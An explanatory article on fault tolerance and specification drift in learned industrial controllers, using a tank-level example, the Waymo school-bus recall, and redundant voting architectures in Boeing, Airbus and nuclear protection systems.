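# Fault tolerance and specification drift in learned autonomous controllers

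## Controllers, faults and safety targets

Fault tolerance is a system's ability to keep delivering its service while part of it is defective. Aircraft and nuclear plants achieve it by duplicating and monitoring equipment, and their designers must work out in advance how combinations of defects could cause an accident. Engineers developed these methods for controllers that people write rule by rule from a list of requirements.

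Some controllers are now produced by training. An algorithm adjusts a program against data or simulated trials until the program scores well, and nobody writes down the rules the program ends up following. A learned controller may depart from its specification, the stated requirements used to judge its behaviour. A departure that appears or grows after the system is approved is called drift. Whether older fault-tolerance methods would catch drift depends on what they assume about faults.

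### The control loop

A control loop has four parts. A sensor measures some quantity in the plant, which is the physical process under control. The controller compares the measurement with a target and computes a command. An actuator, such as a motorised valve, carries out the command, the plant changes, and the sensor measures again. *AI and Operational Boundaries* (Bye, 2026), a paper from the Halden nuclear research project in Norway, defines the control loop more broadly, as every function that directly influences the state of the plant in real time, including human operators. The innermost loop in the paper is a controller that holds the level of a tank.

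The usual written controller for that job is the PID controller, short for proportional, integral and derivative. Its output, as Yokogawa (2023), a Japanese maker of industrial control equipment, explains in a product announcement, is the sum of three calculations on the gap between the target and the current value:

u = Kp·e + Ki·∫e dt + Kd·de/dt

Here u is the valve command and e is the gap, the target level minus the measured level. The first term opens the valve in proportion to the gap. The second keeps growing as long as any gap remains, so the level does not settle slightly short of the target. The third closes the valve slightly when the gap is shrinking fast. An engineer chooses the three constants, and anyone who knows them can calculate the valve command for any history of levels.

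*Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), which the safety consultancy Adelard wrote for the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), describes the main ways training can replace the formula. In supervised learning, each input in the training data is paired with the output the designers want. For a tank, the data could be old records of levels, each paired with the valve setting a skilled operator chose. In reinforcement learning, the designers instead supply a reward function, which scores the results, and the algorithm searches by trial and error for behaviour that raises the score.

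Takami, Asahizawa and Matsubara (2020), in *Applying Reinforcement Learning to Real Equipment System for Process Control*, did this with real water. Their rig has three tanks, one above another. Water enters the top tank through a valve and runs down to the lowest, whose level the controller has to hold at 30%. A change at the valve takes a while to show up at the bottom, which makes the level hard to hold by hand. Every two seconds the controller picked one of five changes to the valve opening: −3, −1, 0, +1 or +3 percentage points. The reward at each step was

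R = 0.1 × (30 − |L − 30|)

where L is the level of the lowest tank in percent. A perfect level earns 3 points, an empty tank 0, and a brimful one −4. Each trial began with the lowest tank drained and ran for 200 steps. Thirty trials took about four hours.

The trained controller immediately opened the valve fully and began to close it before the level reached 30%. It settled in 82 seconds, against 208 for a PID controller, which overshot. This result needs some discounting because two of the three researchers worked for Yokogawa, which later sold the technology, and they tuned the PID controller with a 1942 method that tends to produce overshoot. Once settled, the PID controller also averaged closer to the target (29.96% against 31.36%). Still, the trained controller learned from the reward to close the valve early, without anyone writing a rule for it.

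What the reward left out also mattered. The formula has no term for overflow, so it penalizes a rise from 90% to 100% exactly as much as a rise from 80% to 90%, though on a real plant only the first would spill liquid. Adelard notes more generally that training data ends up serving as the specification of a learned component, and that it is likely to differ somewhere from what the designers intended. In reinforcement learning, the reward plays much the same role. Small choices matter too. Takami and colleagues also trained a version with the same algorithm and reward that received one set of readings per step instead of four, and it never settled.

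### Why use a learned controller for a tank

PID control is simple, readable and a century old, so a plant needs a reason to give it up. Bye reports that engineers in the chemical industry tried a learned controller on a tank's level because a classic PID controller could not be used there, and that it "worked perfectly" after training. Bye took the example from a talk at a 2024 conference of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The session programme, NRC's *The Future of Nuclear*, lists the speaker as Elbert van der Bijl of Yokogawa. In *AI Enables Industrial Autonomous Operations*, van der Bijl (2023) had presented a distillation column at a plant of the chemical company ENEOS Materials, so the tank and the column are quite possibly the same case.

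The column, in Yokkaichi, Japan, purifies butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. According to Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, changes in the weather disturbed the process so much that the existing automation could not keep the liquid level constant, and operators worked two valves by hand. Engineers first trained a controller on a simulator. As a check, operators then entered its proposed valve settings themselves before it was connected to the valves. In early 2022, the controller ran the column for 35 days. The plant holds the level within 5% of the target and uses 40% less steam. Chemical Processing's *How Close Is the Chemical Industry to True Autonomy?* reports that the controller was still in service in December 2025.

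These accounts come from a vendor and a satisfied customer, and they show that the controller is useful but not how often it would fail. Difficulty alone does not force the change either. Water level in a nuclear steam generator is notoriously hard to control because it can rise briefly while the amount of water is falling, an effect engineers call "shrink and swell". Yet variants of the written controller are still widely used there, according to *Water level control of nuclear steam generators using intelligent hierarchical autonomous controller*.

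The plant staff were comfortable partly because the column kept its separate safety instrumentation. Bye argues similarly that, for nuclear use, the controller should be confined to a few inputs and one output, tested for that use, and backed by a conventional safety system on which the claim of safety rests.

A simple tank with this arrangement is enough to test every method that follows. Liquid flows in through one valve and drains at a rate that varies with demand. A learned controller, whose training ended before installation, reads the level and sets the inlet valve. The tank must not overflow. A separate high-level trip, with its own level switch and no learned parts, closes the same valve if the level gets too high.

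This division between control and safety systems is standard. ONR's *Safety Related Systems and Instrumentation* (2023), a guide for the regulator's inspectors, illustrates it with two alarms. A "High" alarm marks an unwelcome trend within the plant's normal range and belongs to the control side. A "High High" alarm means that the plant has left that range and a safety system should act automatically.

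### Faults, errors and failures

Reliability engineers distinguish between faults, errors and failures, mostly following the definitions in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004). A failure is the event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's internal state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the cause of an error.

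Suppose the float in the tank's level sensor corrodes and sticks at 40%. This fault is called dormant while the true level is also 40%, because it does no harm. When the level rises to 60%, the controller's memory still holds 40%, which is an error. The controller opens the valve further and the level leaves its normal range, so the control loop has failed. If the trip then closes the valve before the tank overflows, the tank as a whole has not failed. Fault tolerance means interrupting this sequence before the whole system fails.

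A system can also meet its specification and still fail. Avižienis and colleagues count this as a fault in the specification, and note that people may recognise it only from its consequences. A reward function that omits overflow is a likely example.

The term "fault" fits learned controllers less well than it fits written software, where a programmer can find and correct the faulty line. Adelard calls the notion of a fault inside an AI component contestable, because no engineer designed the part that misbehaves. Correcting a learned controller is also harder, because engineers have to change the data or the model and retrain it, which can change its behaviour on any input, including those it had handled properly.

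### Random and systematic faults

Safety engineers treat hardware faults caused by wear, such as a welded relay or a corroded sensor, as random. These faults affect one unit at a time, while others of the same make can keep working for years, and engineers can estimate their rate from maintenance records. Design faults, such as a mistake in a program or a circuit diagram, are systematic. They are present in every identical copy from the day of manufacture and cause an error whenever an input triggers them.

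Say that a control computer has one chance in a thousand of breaking down during a year. Fit two, let them wear out independently, and the chance of losing both in the same year is

0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001,

one in a million. Now say that the hardware is perfect but the program mishandles a certain input, which has one chance in a thousand of turning up during the year. Both computers receive it and both fail. The chance is still one in a thousand, and the second computer has bought nothing.

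Faults in a learned controller's software count as systematic. Copies contain the same trained parameters, and Bye observes that machine-learning algorithms, unlike large language models, can to some extent count as deterministic software, which gives the same output for the same input. Adelard agrees that failures of AI components are systematic in principle, but finds it more practical to treat them as random because nobody can say precisely which inputs will cause them.

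Unlike a relay's failure rate, a learned controller's failure rate depends on the mix of inputs its plant supplies as well as on the controller itself. If that mix changes, the old rate no longer applies, even if nothing inside the controller has changed.

### How safe is safe enough

Aviation regulators base the permitted frequency of a failure on the harm it would cause. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), US Federal Aviation Administration guidance for large aircraft, grades failures by the severity of their consequences and sets a permitted average probability per flight hour for each grade.

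| Severity | Typical effect | Permitted probability per flight hour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin, some discomfort | About 10⁻³ or less |
| Major | Significant loss of margin, possible injuries | About 10⁻⁵ or less |
| Hazardous | Large loss of margin, serious or fatal injury to a few people | About 10⁻⁷ or less |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | About 10⁻⁹ or less |

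The FAA's term for the last row is "extremely improbable", which means that nobody expects the event to occur during the entire life of all aircraft of the type. A thousand aircraft flying 60,000 hours each make 60 million hours, and at 10⁻⁹ per hour the expected number of such events is 0.06. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains that the 10⁻⁹ figure comes from a requirement that all systems together should cause less than one accident in ten million hours. A large aircraft has perhaps 100 failure conditions that could kill, so each is limited to a hundredth of that rate, or 10⁻⁹ per hour.

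No single failure may be catastrophic, however improbable it is. The FAA treats any set of failures as a single failure unless the applicant can show that they are independent, so two computers running the same program count as one item with respect to that program. The agency also distinguishes failures from design mistakes, which it calls errors. For complex systems, where exhaustive testing is impossible or impractical, it accepts development assurance, a disciplined process for finding and correcting mistakes in requirements, design and implementation. Most weaknesses of a learned controller are mistakes of this kind.

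Nuclear protection systems rarely have to act, so regulators ask for their probability of failure on demand (the chance that the system does not act when the plant needs it) rather than a failure rate per hour. ONR's *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023) treats 10⁻⁴ as the lowest probability that anyone can justifiably claim for a single computer-based safety system. For computer-based control systems, even a claim of fewer than about 0.3 failures a year needs fuller justification. Whether anyone can demonstrate such figures for a learned controller is a separate question.

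The two kinds of number combine by multiplication. Let the tank's controller fail in the dangerous direction 0.3 times a year, and let the trip fail on one demand in a thousand. Then the tank overflows

0.3 × 0.001 = 0.0003 times a year,

or about once in 3,300 years. If an overflow would kill people and the owners adopted aviation's 10⁻⁹ per hour, which is roughly 0.000009 per year of continuous running, the tank would miss the target by a factor of more than thirty. A trip at ONR's limit of 10⁻⁴ would still leave it three times too high, so the controller would have to improve as well. As ONR points out, the rate of demands on a safety system contributes directly to the frequency of accidents.

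### Three premises

That multiplication is valid only if channels fail independently. A channel is one complete path from sensor through computer to command, and redundant systems have several, usually with a voter to choose among their outputs. The controller and the trip are different kinds of channel, but they share a valve, so both fail if it sticks open. Suppose they also shared a level sensor, and it stuck at a low reading once in a hundred years. The controller would keep filling, the trip would stay inactive, and overflows would occur at about thirty times the calculated rate. Learned controllers can also give the same wrong answer to the same input, even when they are physically separate.

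Protection also depends on a monitor recognising unsafe behaviour. The trip's check is simple, because it compares one level with one threshold. It is much harder to tell from the valve movements alone, while the level is still normal, that the controller has gone wrong. According to Yokogawa, operators telephoned a manager several times during the 35 days at Yokkaichi to ask whether they could switch the controller off. The controller was working properly, but it moved the valves in ways they had not thought of. Adelard sees the same difficulty for automatic monitors when a system reaches its goal by unconventional steps.

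Finally, safety analysis assumes that engineers can list the ways in which a system may fail. They can do this for a valve, which may stick open, stick shut, leak or move too slowly. The FAA notes that even complicated software may have only a few kinds of failure when seen from outside, and the main ways the tank's controller can fail are by opening the valve too far, closing it too far or acting too late. But nobody can list all the situations that would cause these failures. The better of the two controllers that Takami and colleagues trained takes 24 readings at a time. Even with only ten possible values per reading, there would be 10²⁴ combinations. The plant will never produce most of them, and no one knows which of the rest the controller would get wrong.

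## How a controller comes to depart from its specification

A controller that met its specification when it was approved can later violate it, and the cause may lie outside the controller. Parts can wear, the surroundings can change, and engineers can retrain the controller or update its software. People can also come to want something that the written specification does not include.

The tank example needs a fuller specification to show these four kinds of drift. The learned controller must aim for a level of 50% and keep it between 30% and 70%, and the separate trip must close the inlet valve at 90%. As before, the controller fails in the dangerous direction 0.3 times a year and the trip fails on one demand in a thousand, so the tank overflows about once in 3,300 years.

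### A sensor loses its calibration

Suppose the controller's level sensor begins to read low, by half a percentage point more each month. The controller holds the reading at 50%, so the true level rises by the same amount. After 40 months it reaches 70%, the top of the permitted range, and after 80 months it reaches 90%, where the trip acts. The control room display shows 50% throughout. The danger grows well before the level reaches 90%, because at 70% a disturbance of 20 points is enough to trigger the trip, compared with 40 points at the start.

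A PID controller would do the same, and the old remedy works for both. A technician checks the sensor against a dipstick once a year and resets it, which limits the error to six points.

The two controllers differ more if the learned one also reads the flows into and out of the tank. A faulty level sensor then produces combinations of level and flow readings that cannot occur when the system is working properly, and the training data probably contained none of them. Adelard expects surprising behaviour mostly on inputs that the training data represent poorly, such as those caused by the failure of a neighbouring component. A sensor fault that would cause a predictable error in a PID controller could therefore have almost any effect on a learned one.

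### The surroundings change

Now leave every part in perfect order. Say that the controller handles everything well except a sudden fall in demand, when it closes the valve too late one time in ten. If demand falls suddenly three times a year, that accounts for the whole 0.3 failures. Then a new customer downstream starts working in batches, and sudden falls come thirty times a year. The controller now fails three times a year, and the tank overflows

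3 × 0.001 = 0.003 times a year,

or about once in 330 years.

Test results depend on the mix of inputs in the same way. This controller would fail 5% of the time on a test set in which half the cases are sudden falls, but only 0.1% of the time if one case in a hundred were a sudden fall. Adelard wants training data to match the job both in the types of input and in how common each type is, but allows test data a different mix because testers need plenty of the cases that worry them. That is sensible, but it means the failure rate in a test can differ from the rate in service. To estimate the rate in service, testers have to reweight the results by how often each kind of input occurs there, and do it again when the plant changes. Statistical methods can detect some of these changes from the inputs alone.

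### What training leaves open

A learned controller that does well on familiar inputs may not behave sensibly on unfamiliar ones. Training leaves it under-specified, because the data and the reward determine its behaviour on some inputs but not on others.

People usually train a system because they cannot write down the right output for every input. Adelard points out that if they could, they could probably build the system without AI. The tank has a clear requirement for the result, a level between 30% and 70%, but this does not specify how far the valve should open for a given set of readings. The controller has to learn that from examples or a reward, which have little bearing on situations that never came up in training.

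Two invented controllers show how much room this leaves. With L for the level in percent and u for the valve opening in percent, controller A follows

u = 100 − L

and controller B follows

u = 100 − L + (L − 30)(L − 50)(L − 70)/1000,

with any result below 0 or above 100 cut off at those limits.

| Level | Valve opening, A | Valve opening, B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 70% | 70% |
| 40% | 60% | 63% |
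| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 40% | 37% |
| 70% | 30% | 30% |
| 90% | 10% | 58% |
| 100% | 0% | 100% |

When the tank is between 30% and 70% full, controllers A and B never differ by much more than three points. If the examples all come from that range, and the tests accept anything within five points, both controllers pass every test. At a full tank, A shuts the valve and B opens it completely. No engineer would write B, but the examples don't rule it out.

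Alexander D'Amour and colleagues found the same thing in real models in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). In one experiment, they trained several copies of a model that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The copies differed only in the random numbers used during training, and they scored almost equally on ordinary test images. Their scores varied much more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data, so the developers could not have used the ordinary test to decide which copy to choose.

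More testing helps only up to a point. Adelard warns that an AI model's output can vary erratically from one input to the next, so a model that performs well on two neighbouring inputs may still fail on those between them. Developers who adjust the data and the model after every disappointing test also risk fitting the model to the tests.

### Retraining, updates and learning in service

Suppose the engineers install controller A and find that it refills the tank too slowly. At a level of 20% it opens the valve to 80%, and they want 90%. In a written controller they could add a rule for levels below 25% and leave everything else alone. A trained controller has parameters instead of rules. Write A as

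u = a − b·x,

where x is the level as a fraction of a full tank and training has set both a and b to 100. The smallest adjustment to the two numbers that gives 90% at x = 0.2 (smallest in the sum of the squared changes) is a = 109.6 and b = 98.1. The refilling problem is solved. But at x = 1 the opening is now 109.6 − 98.1 = 11.5%, so the valve no longer shuts when the tank is full.

Training algorithms work in much the same way. They adjust the parameters in whatever direction reduces the error on the new examples, but each parameter also affects the output for other inputs. The toy example exaggerates the damage, since a network with thousands of parameters can change its output for some inputs with less effect on others, and engineers normally retrain on the old examples together with the new ones. Retraining this way protects the old behaviour where there were old examples. Where there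 were none, the output can change, and according to Adelard, nobody can currently predict how it will change for all but the simplest models.

Adelard expects that fixing one specific weakness in a learned controller will require repeating all the testing, and usually the whole training process. In conventional software, developers mostly test the new feature and rerun the existing checks on the rest. After a learned controller is changed, even the old version's good service record is doubtful evidence about the new one.

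Some controllers go on learning after installation. This lets them follow slow changes in their inputs, such as the growing number of batch customers, but they can also lose abilities they no longer exercise, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. If the tank's controller did this through a calm summer, it would adjust its parameters only on calm days, and by autumn it might handle a sudden fall in demand worse than it did in spring. Adelard argues that approving such a system would require showing that every change it could make to itself is safe, which is probably infeasible in most cases. The consultancy mostly assumes that learning stops before deployment, as it does for the tank. That removes one source of drift but leaves the controller unable to adapt to changes in its surroundings.

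### When the specification no longer fits

Suppose the plant's fire crew starts to count on the tank as a reserve and needs it at least half full, but nobody amends the specification. On quiet nights the controller lets the level sink to 35%, which the specification permits and which would not trigger an alarm set at 30% and 70%. One night there is a fire, and the tank is too low. Strictly speaking, the controller has not drifted, because it still follows the specification, which no longer matches what people want.

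Hand-written controllers can have this problem too, but training can make it worse. If the reward also included a bonus for saving pump energy, the controller might well learn to stay at 31% every night. Adelard notes that requirements for AI systems tend to be broad, with unaddressed edge cases and wording that readers interpret differently.

Organisations drift as well, usually without anyone deciding to. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). The design allowed no erosion of the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets, but hot gas eroded some of them on early flights. The shuttles returned safely, so engineers and managers came to accept some erosion, and then more, until a seal failed in January 1986 and seven astronauts died. Vaughan called this gradual acceptance the normalisation of deviance.

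Scott Snook described something similar in *Friendly Fire* (2000), a study of how American fighters shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq in 1994, killing 26 people. He called this practical drift, the slow separation of local practice from written procedure. Each unit had adapted the rules to its own work, and the adaptations did no harm until the units had to depend on one another.

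At the tank, drift might begin with a "High" alarm that keeps clearing by itself. Operators learn to silence it, and eventually somebody raises the setting from 70% to 75% to stop the nuisance alarms. If the next controller learns from records of the operators' actions, it will learn their habits rather than the procedure.

### Drift or an old fault

A departure that appears after three good years may be a dormant fault rather than drift. Controller B would open the valve at a full tank from its first day, but it might run for years before the level rose high enough to reveal the fault.

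Design faults are hard to distinguish from drift in a learned controller's surroundings, because the controller's parameters already determined how it would respond to the new inputs. A workable test is whether the input that caused the problem lies inside the operating domain, the range of conditions for which the controller was approved. If it does, the approval missed a design fault, and the tests are suspect. If it lies outside, the surroundings have drifted, and the owner can restore the old conditions or have the controller approved for the new ones.

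Engineers need good records to apply this test, so that they can feed the recorded inputs to a stored copy of the approved version. If that copy gives a different command from the deployed controller, something in the controller has changed since approval. If it gives the same wrong command, they still have to check the sensor and compare the conditions with the operating domain. Adelard asks developers to keep close control of data, models and versions so that they can reproduce the final system, and the replay is impossible without this control. People outside the company can rarely run these checks because they see only the failure.

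### Waymo and the school buses

Regulators have a well-documented example from Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company. Texas drivers approaching a stopped school bus must stop and stay stopped while it displays its stop signals. In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's cars began to stop or slow for school buses and then drive on while the red lights were still flashing or the stop arm was out.

Waymo gives its explanation in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The driving software already had features to keep a car from holding up priority vehicles, including public and school buses. A release dated 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the software predicted what other road users were about to do. With the new predictions, a car waiting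 for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle, and moved off to clear the road.

So a change to prediction altered behaviour at school buses, the sort of side effect Adelard warns of. The recall report does not specify whether the changed part was a trained model, although companies generally use trained models for prediction. It is also unclear whether the fault was new. According to Waymo, the remedy stops the software from prioritising getting out of the way over staying stopped for a school bus. If that priority existed before the August release, it was a dormant fault, harmless until the new predictions activated it.

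Outside observers could not have told these explanations apart. School buses had just returned to the road for the new school year, so cars that had always mishandled them would also have started committing violations that autumn. NHTSA opened an evaluation on 17 October, after a car in Atlanta drove around a stopped bus. The fleet was covering about two million miles a week, and NHTSA thought it highly likely that similar incidents had happened before, which is consistent with either an old fault or a new one. Only Waymo's records linked the behaviour to the August release, and the first known event was on 22 September.

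Waymo's engineers found the cause in October, and the company installed a fix on all affected cars between 5 and 17 November. It linked the behaviour to 12 traffic citations and no collisions. On 5 December it announced a voluntary recall of 3,067 vehicles, which it filed five days later. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that the company considered its fixes sufficient and declined a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts.

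The Austin school district was not satisfied, and in a letter that NHTSA has published, it counted 19 violations since the start of the school year, about 1.5 a week. In one, a student was still in the road when the car drove past. Five of the 19 came after 5 November, when Waymo had written to the district that updates were in place. Because the installation took until 17 November, some of those five cars may still have been running the old software. That delay does not explain the later violations. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026) reports that Waymo tested its software on the district's buses in December and that the count had reached 24 by mid-January.

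One of the January incidents had a different cause, at least in part. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed it from video in its preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On the morning of 12 January, a Waymo car with nobody inside approached a school bus that was picking up students in Austin. The car was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent a remote assistant in Michigan a question about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

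In this case, the software stopped correctly and asked an appropriate question, but a person answered it incorrectly. To the school district, this was another Waymo car passing a bus. A count of violations alone therefore cannot show whether the November fix failed, a later update undid it, or the remaining incidents came from another part of the system.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query (RQ26006) into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to assess whether the fix was adequate and what caused the incidents that followed it. Reuters reported in Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after the date on which Waymo declared the fix complete. NHTSA has not found that the fix failed, but the query could lead to a new or wider recall. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents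 It Counted Came After the* (2026), a blog post that quotes the filing, adds that NHTSA has kept the total number of incidents confidential.

Without that total, "most" is hard to interpret. The faulty release was in wide use for only about nine weeks before the fix was complete, while the following twelve months contained perhaps 35 weeks of school. If the incidents span that whole period, most could have happened after the fix even if the weekly rate had dropped to somewhat over a quarter of its earlier level. That would be a real improvement, but still well short of the legal requirement that every car stay stopped.

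Waymo replied, in a statement Bot Mutiny also quotes, that it has made significant improvements and has "received no citations since March". This is weaker than a claim of no violations, since someone has to record a violation and decide to issue a citation, and school buses mostly stay off the road in summer. Still, both statements can be true. The later incidents may have clustered between November 2025 and March 2026, then stopped because of a further change in the software or in the remote assistants' work.

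Waymo has had a similar experience on freeways. In June 2026 it decided on a recall because its cars had driven into closed construction lanes. It told NHTSA that the software had wrongly prioritised avoiding other hazards, had failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. Waymo updated the software, but *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eleven more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 9 November, none of which caused a collision or an injury. Nobody has shown that the cause was the same. This time Waymo has taken its cars off freeways while it works on the problem, narrowing the operating domain before it tries to correct the controller again.

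## Redundant channels and voting in aircraft and reactors

Waymo's engineers needed weeks to trace the school bus violations to one software release. An aircraft must handle a flight control fault before anyone can diagnose it, so designers have several channels do the same job at once and compare the results. If one of three channels disagrees with the other two, it is probably faulty, and the system can exclude its output.

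### How a voter finds the bad channel

Voting is simplest when each channel has a binary output. Suppose the tank's high-level trip has three level switches instead of one, and each signals the inlet valve to close when the level passes 90%. The voter closes the valve if at least two switches send that signal. If one switch sticks in the "low" or "high" position, the other two can outvote it, which prevents a missed trip or a false one.

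Measurements need a different rule, because healthy sensors rarely agree exactly. Three good level sensors might read 49.7%, 50.2% and 50.4%, and a voter that requires two identical values would find no match. Designers often use mid-value selection, which sorts the readings and takes the middle one. If the third sensor jumps to 90%, the middle value is 50.2%, while the average would be 63.3%. The middle value stays within the range of the two good readings, however far off the third one is.

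Mid-value selection makes a bad reading harmless but leaves the bad sensor in service, so the voter also rejects any channel that differs from the middle value by more than a set threshold for longer than a set time, say five points for ten seconds. A much tighter threshold would cause the voter to reject good sensors whenever the water sloshed, while a much looser one would let large errors go unnoticed until a second sensor failed.

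This arrangement catches the slow loss of calibration in the tank's single sensor, which read low by an extra half point each month. With two good sensors beside it, the voter would reject it after about ten months, and the tank's level would hardly have moved. But if all three sensors were of the same make and drifted together, their readings would match and the voter would reject none of them.

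After one of three channels is rejected, two remain. If they disagree, one of them is wrong, but the comparison doesn't show which. The tank's trip can act on the higher reading, since closing the inlet prevents an overflow. An aircraft in flight usually has no response that is safe whichever channel is wrong.

### Missed trips and spurious trips

Let p be the chance that a channel fails when the plant needs it, and suppose that channels fail independently. A two-out-of-three system fails if exactly two channels fail or if all three do. There are three possible pairs, and each has a probability p²(1 − p) of failing while the remaining channel works. All three fail with probability p³. The total is

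P = 3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³.

For p = 10⁻⁴, this gives about 3 × 10⁻⁸, roughly 3,300 times lower than for a single channel.

The advantage of voting shrinks as the channels become less reliable. Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, applies the same formula to separately written programs. If half of all such programs contain a fault, three chosen at random also have a one-half chance of a fault-free majority, so voting is no better than using a single program. If more than half contain a fault, voting is worse.

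Without repair, a voting triple lasts on average only 5/6 as long as a single channel. The first of its three channels fails after an average of 1/3 of a single channel's average life, and one of the remaining two fails after a further 1/2. The triple is still much more reliable than a single channel early on, and flights and maintenance intervals end within that early period.

A protection system can also fail by tripping when nothing is wrong. Spurious trips cost production, and operators who see too many may start to override them. Here are the chances of both failures for the common voting rules, if each channel has one chance in 10,000 of missing a real emergency and the same chance of raising a false alarm:

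| Channels needed to trip | Missed trip | Spurious trip |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 of 1 | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁴ |
| 1 of 2 | 10⁻⁸ | 2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 2 of 2 | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁸ |
| 2 of 3 | 3 × 10⁻⁸ | 3 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 2 of 4 | 4 × 10⁻¹² | 6 × 10⁻⁸ |

One-out-of-two voting is safer than two-out-of-three but trips falsely thousands of times as often. Bishop similarly compares a voting triple with a pair of programs that shuts the plant down on any disagreement, an arrangement common in shutdown systems. The risk that the pair is unsafe can be as little as a third of the risk that the triple has a faulty majority.

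Two-out-of-four voting misses a trip only if three channels fail. It produces twice as many spurious trips as two-out-of-three, because four channels contain six pairs that could raise a false alarm together, while three channels contain only three. Its practical advantage is during maintenance. When technicians take one of four channels out of service, the other three can run as two-out-of-three. A three-channel system would be left with two channels and would have to use either one-out-of-two, which trips on a single false alarm, or two-out-of-two, which misses a trip if either channel fails.

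A regulator would not accept the figure of 4 × 10⁻¹². ONR accepts no claimed failure probability below 10⁻⁴ for a single computer-based safety system, and the table covers only independent failures. If one channel failure in a thousand had a cause that disabled all four channels, the chance of a missed trip would be about 10⁻⁷, or 25,000 times higher.

The tank shows the same limit. Its trip fails on one demand in a thousand. Let the switch account for 0.0008 of that and the inlet valve for 0.0002. Three voting switches reduce the switch's share to about 0.000002, but the valve's share stays, so the tank overflows

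0.3 × 0.000202 ≈ 0.00006 times a year,

or about once in 16,500 years. That is five times better than before and still about seven times worse than the aviation target. A second valve would now help far more than a fourth switch.

### How Boeing and Airbus arrange their computers

In a fly-by-wire aircraft, the pilot's controls send electrical signals to computers, which move the control surfaces on the wings and tail. *Design considerations in Boeing 777 fly-by-wire computers* (Yeh, 1998) describes triple redundancy as central to the 777's system. The redundancy covers the computers, electrical power, hydraulic power and communication paths, because three computers on one power supply would all stop if that supply failed.

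The 777 has three primary flight computers, each with three lanes that use processors from different makers. Engineers call this arrangement "triple-triple". In each computer, one lane calculates where the control surfaces should go, while the other two check its output and can disconnect it. The computers exchange their proposed commands, and each uses the middle value of the three. Because the processors differ, a flaw in one design should affect only one lane in each computer. But all nine lanes run programs compiled from the same source code, so the different processors don't protect against a mistake in that code.

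*Airbus Fly-by-Wire* (Traverse, Lacaze and Souyris, 2006) describes flight control computers that each have a command channel, which moves the control surfaces, and a monitoring channel, which checks the command channel. If their results differ significantly, relays disconnect the whole computer. There is no need to identify the faulty channel, because another computer is already running and takes over almost immediately.

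On the A340-600, four such computers can control the aircraft's pitch, and any one of them is enough. Three would have met the safety objectives, but Airbus added a fourth so that the aircraft could take off with one already broken.

The computers are also of two types, with different processors, software and code-generation tools. The primary type runs the elaborate control laws, including protections that keep the pilot within safe limits. The secondary type does less and is more robust because it is simpler. Within each computer, the command and monitoring channels share a basic hardware design but run different software.

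Traverse and colleagues, all of Airbus, report two flights on which the second type of computer proved useful. On an A320, the air conditioning failed and the rising temperature disabled both computers of one type, because a batch contained a component that could not tolerate the full specified temperature range. On an A340, an unusual failure in a single component temporarily disabled all three primary computers. More copies of the same computer would not necessarily have helped in either case.

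Keeping the two types different has become harder as the number of component suppliers has fallen, because two teams choosing parts independently are increasingly likely to choose some of the same ones. Airbus therefore has the teams decide together which parts each will use. This makes the teams less independent but keeps the hardware different.

### Four divisions and a backup

A reactor protection system automatically inserts the control rods and starts emergency equipment when needed. In many modern pressurised water reactors, the system has four divisions, each with its own sensors, processors and power supply, kept physically apart so that a fire cannot reach them all. Each division compares its measurements with fixed limits and sends the result to the others. The reactor trips when at least two divisions signal a trip.

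If the four divisions run the same software, one design fault could disable all of them. Designers therefore add a backup that uses different technology. *Analysis and Validation of the Coping with Common-Cause Failure* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the backup in China's CAP1400 reactor. It can start six protective actions automatically and lets operators start ten more by hand. The researchers reanalyzed every accident in the plant's safety report, assuming that the main digital protection system had failed at the same moment, and found that the backup could cope with all of them. They work for the Shanghai institute that designed the reactor, so this is the designer's own case for the backup. The test is still demanding, because it assumes that all four divisions fail together instead of multiplying their failure probabilities.

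### When a faulty unit sends different values

The faulty channels described so far send the same wrong value to every receiver. A fault is worse when receivers read different values from the same signal. For example, a weak transmitter can produce a voltage between the levels for 0 and 1, which one receiver reads as 0 and another as 1. This is called a Byzantine fault, after *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), in which Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease imagined generals who must agree on a plan although some of them are traitors.

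Suppose computer C reads the tank's level and sends the result to computers A and B, which must act on it in the same way. C is faulty and sends "high" to A and "low" to B. A and B then exchange what they received, so A has "high" from C and a report from B that C sent "low".

A cannot tell whether C sent different values to A and B, or C is healthy and B is misreporting C's value. If C is healthy, A should act on "high", and because A can't rule this out, it has to act on "high" in both cases. By the same reasoning, B has to act on "low". If C did send different values, two healthy computers therefore act on opposite values.

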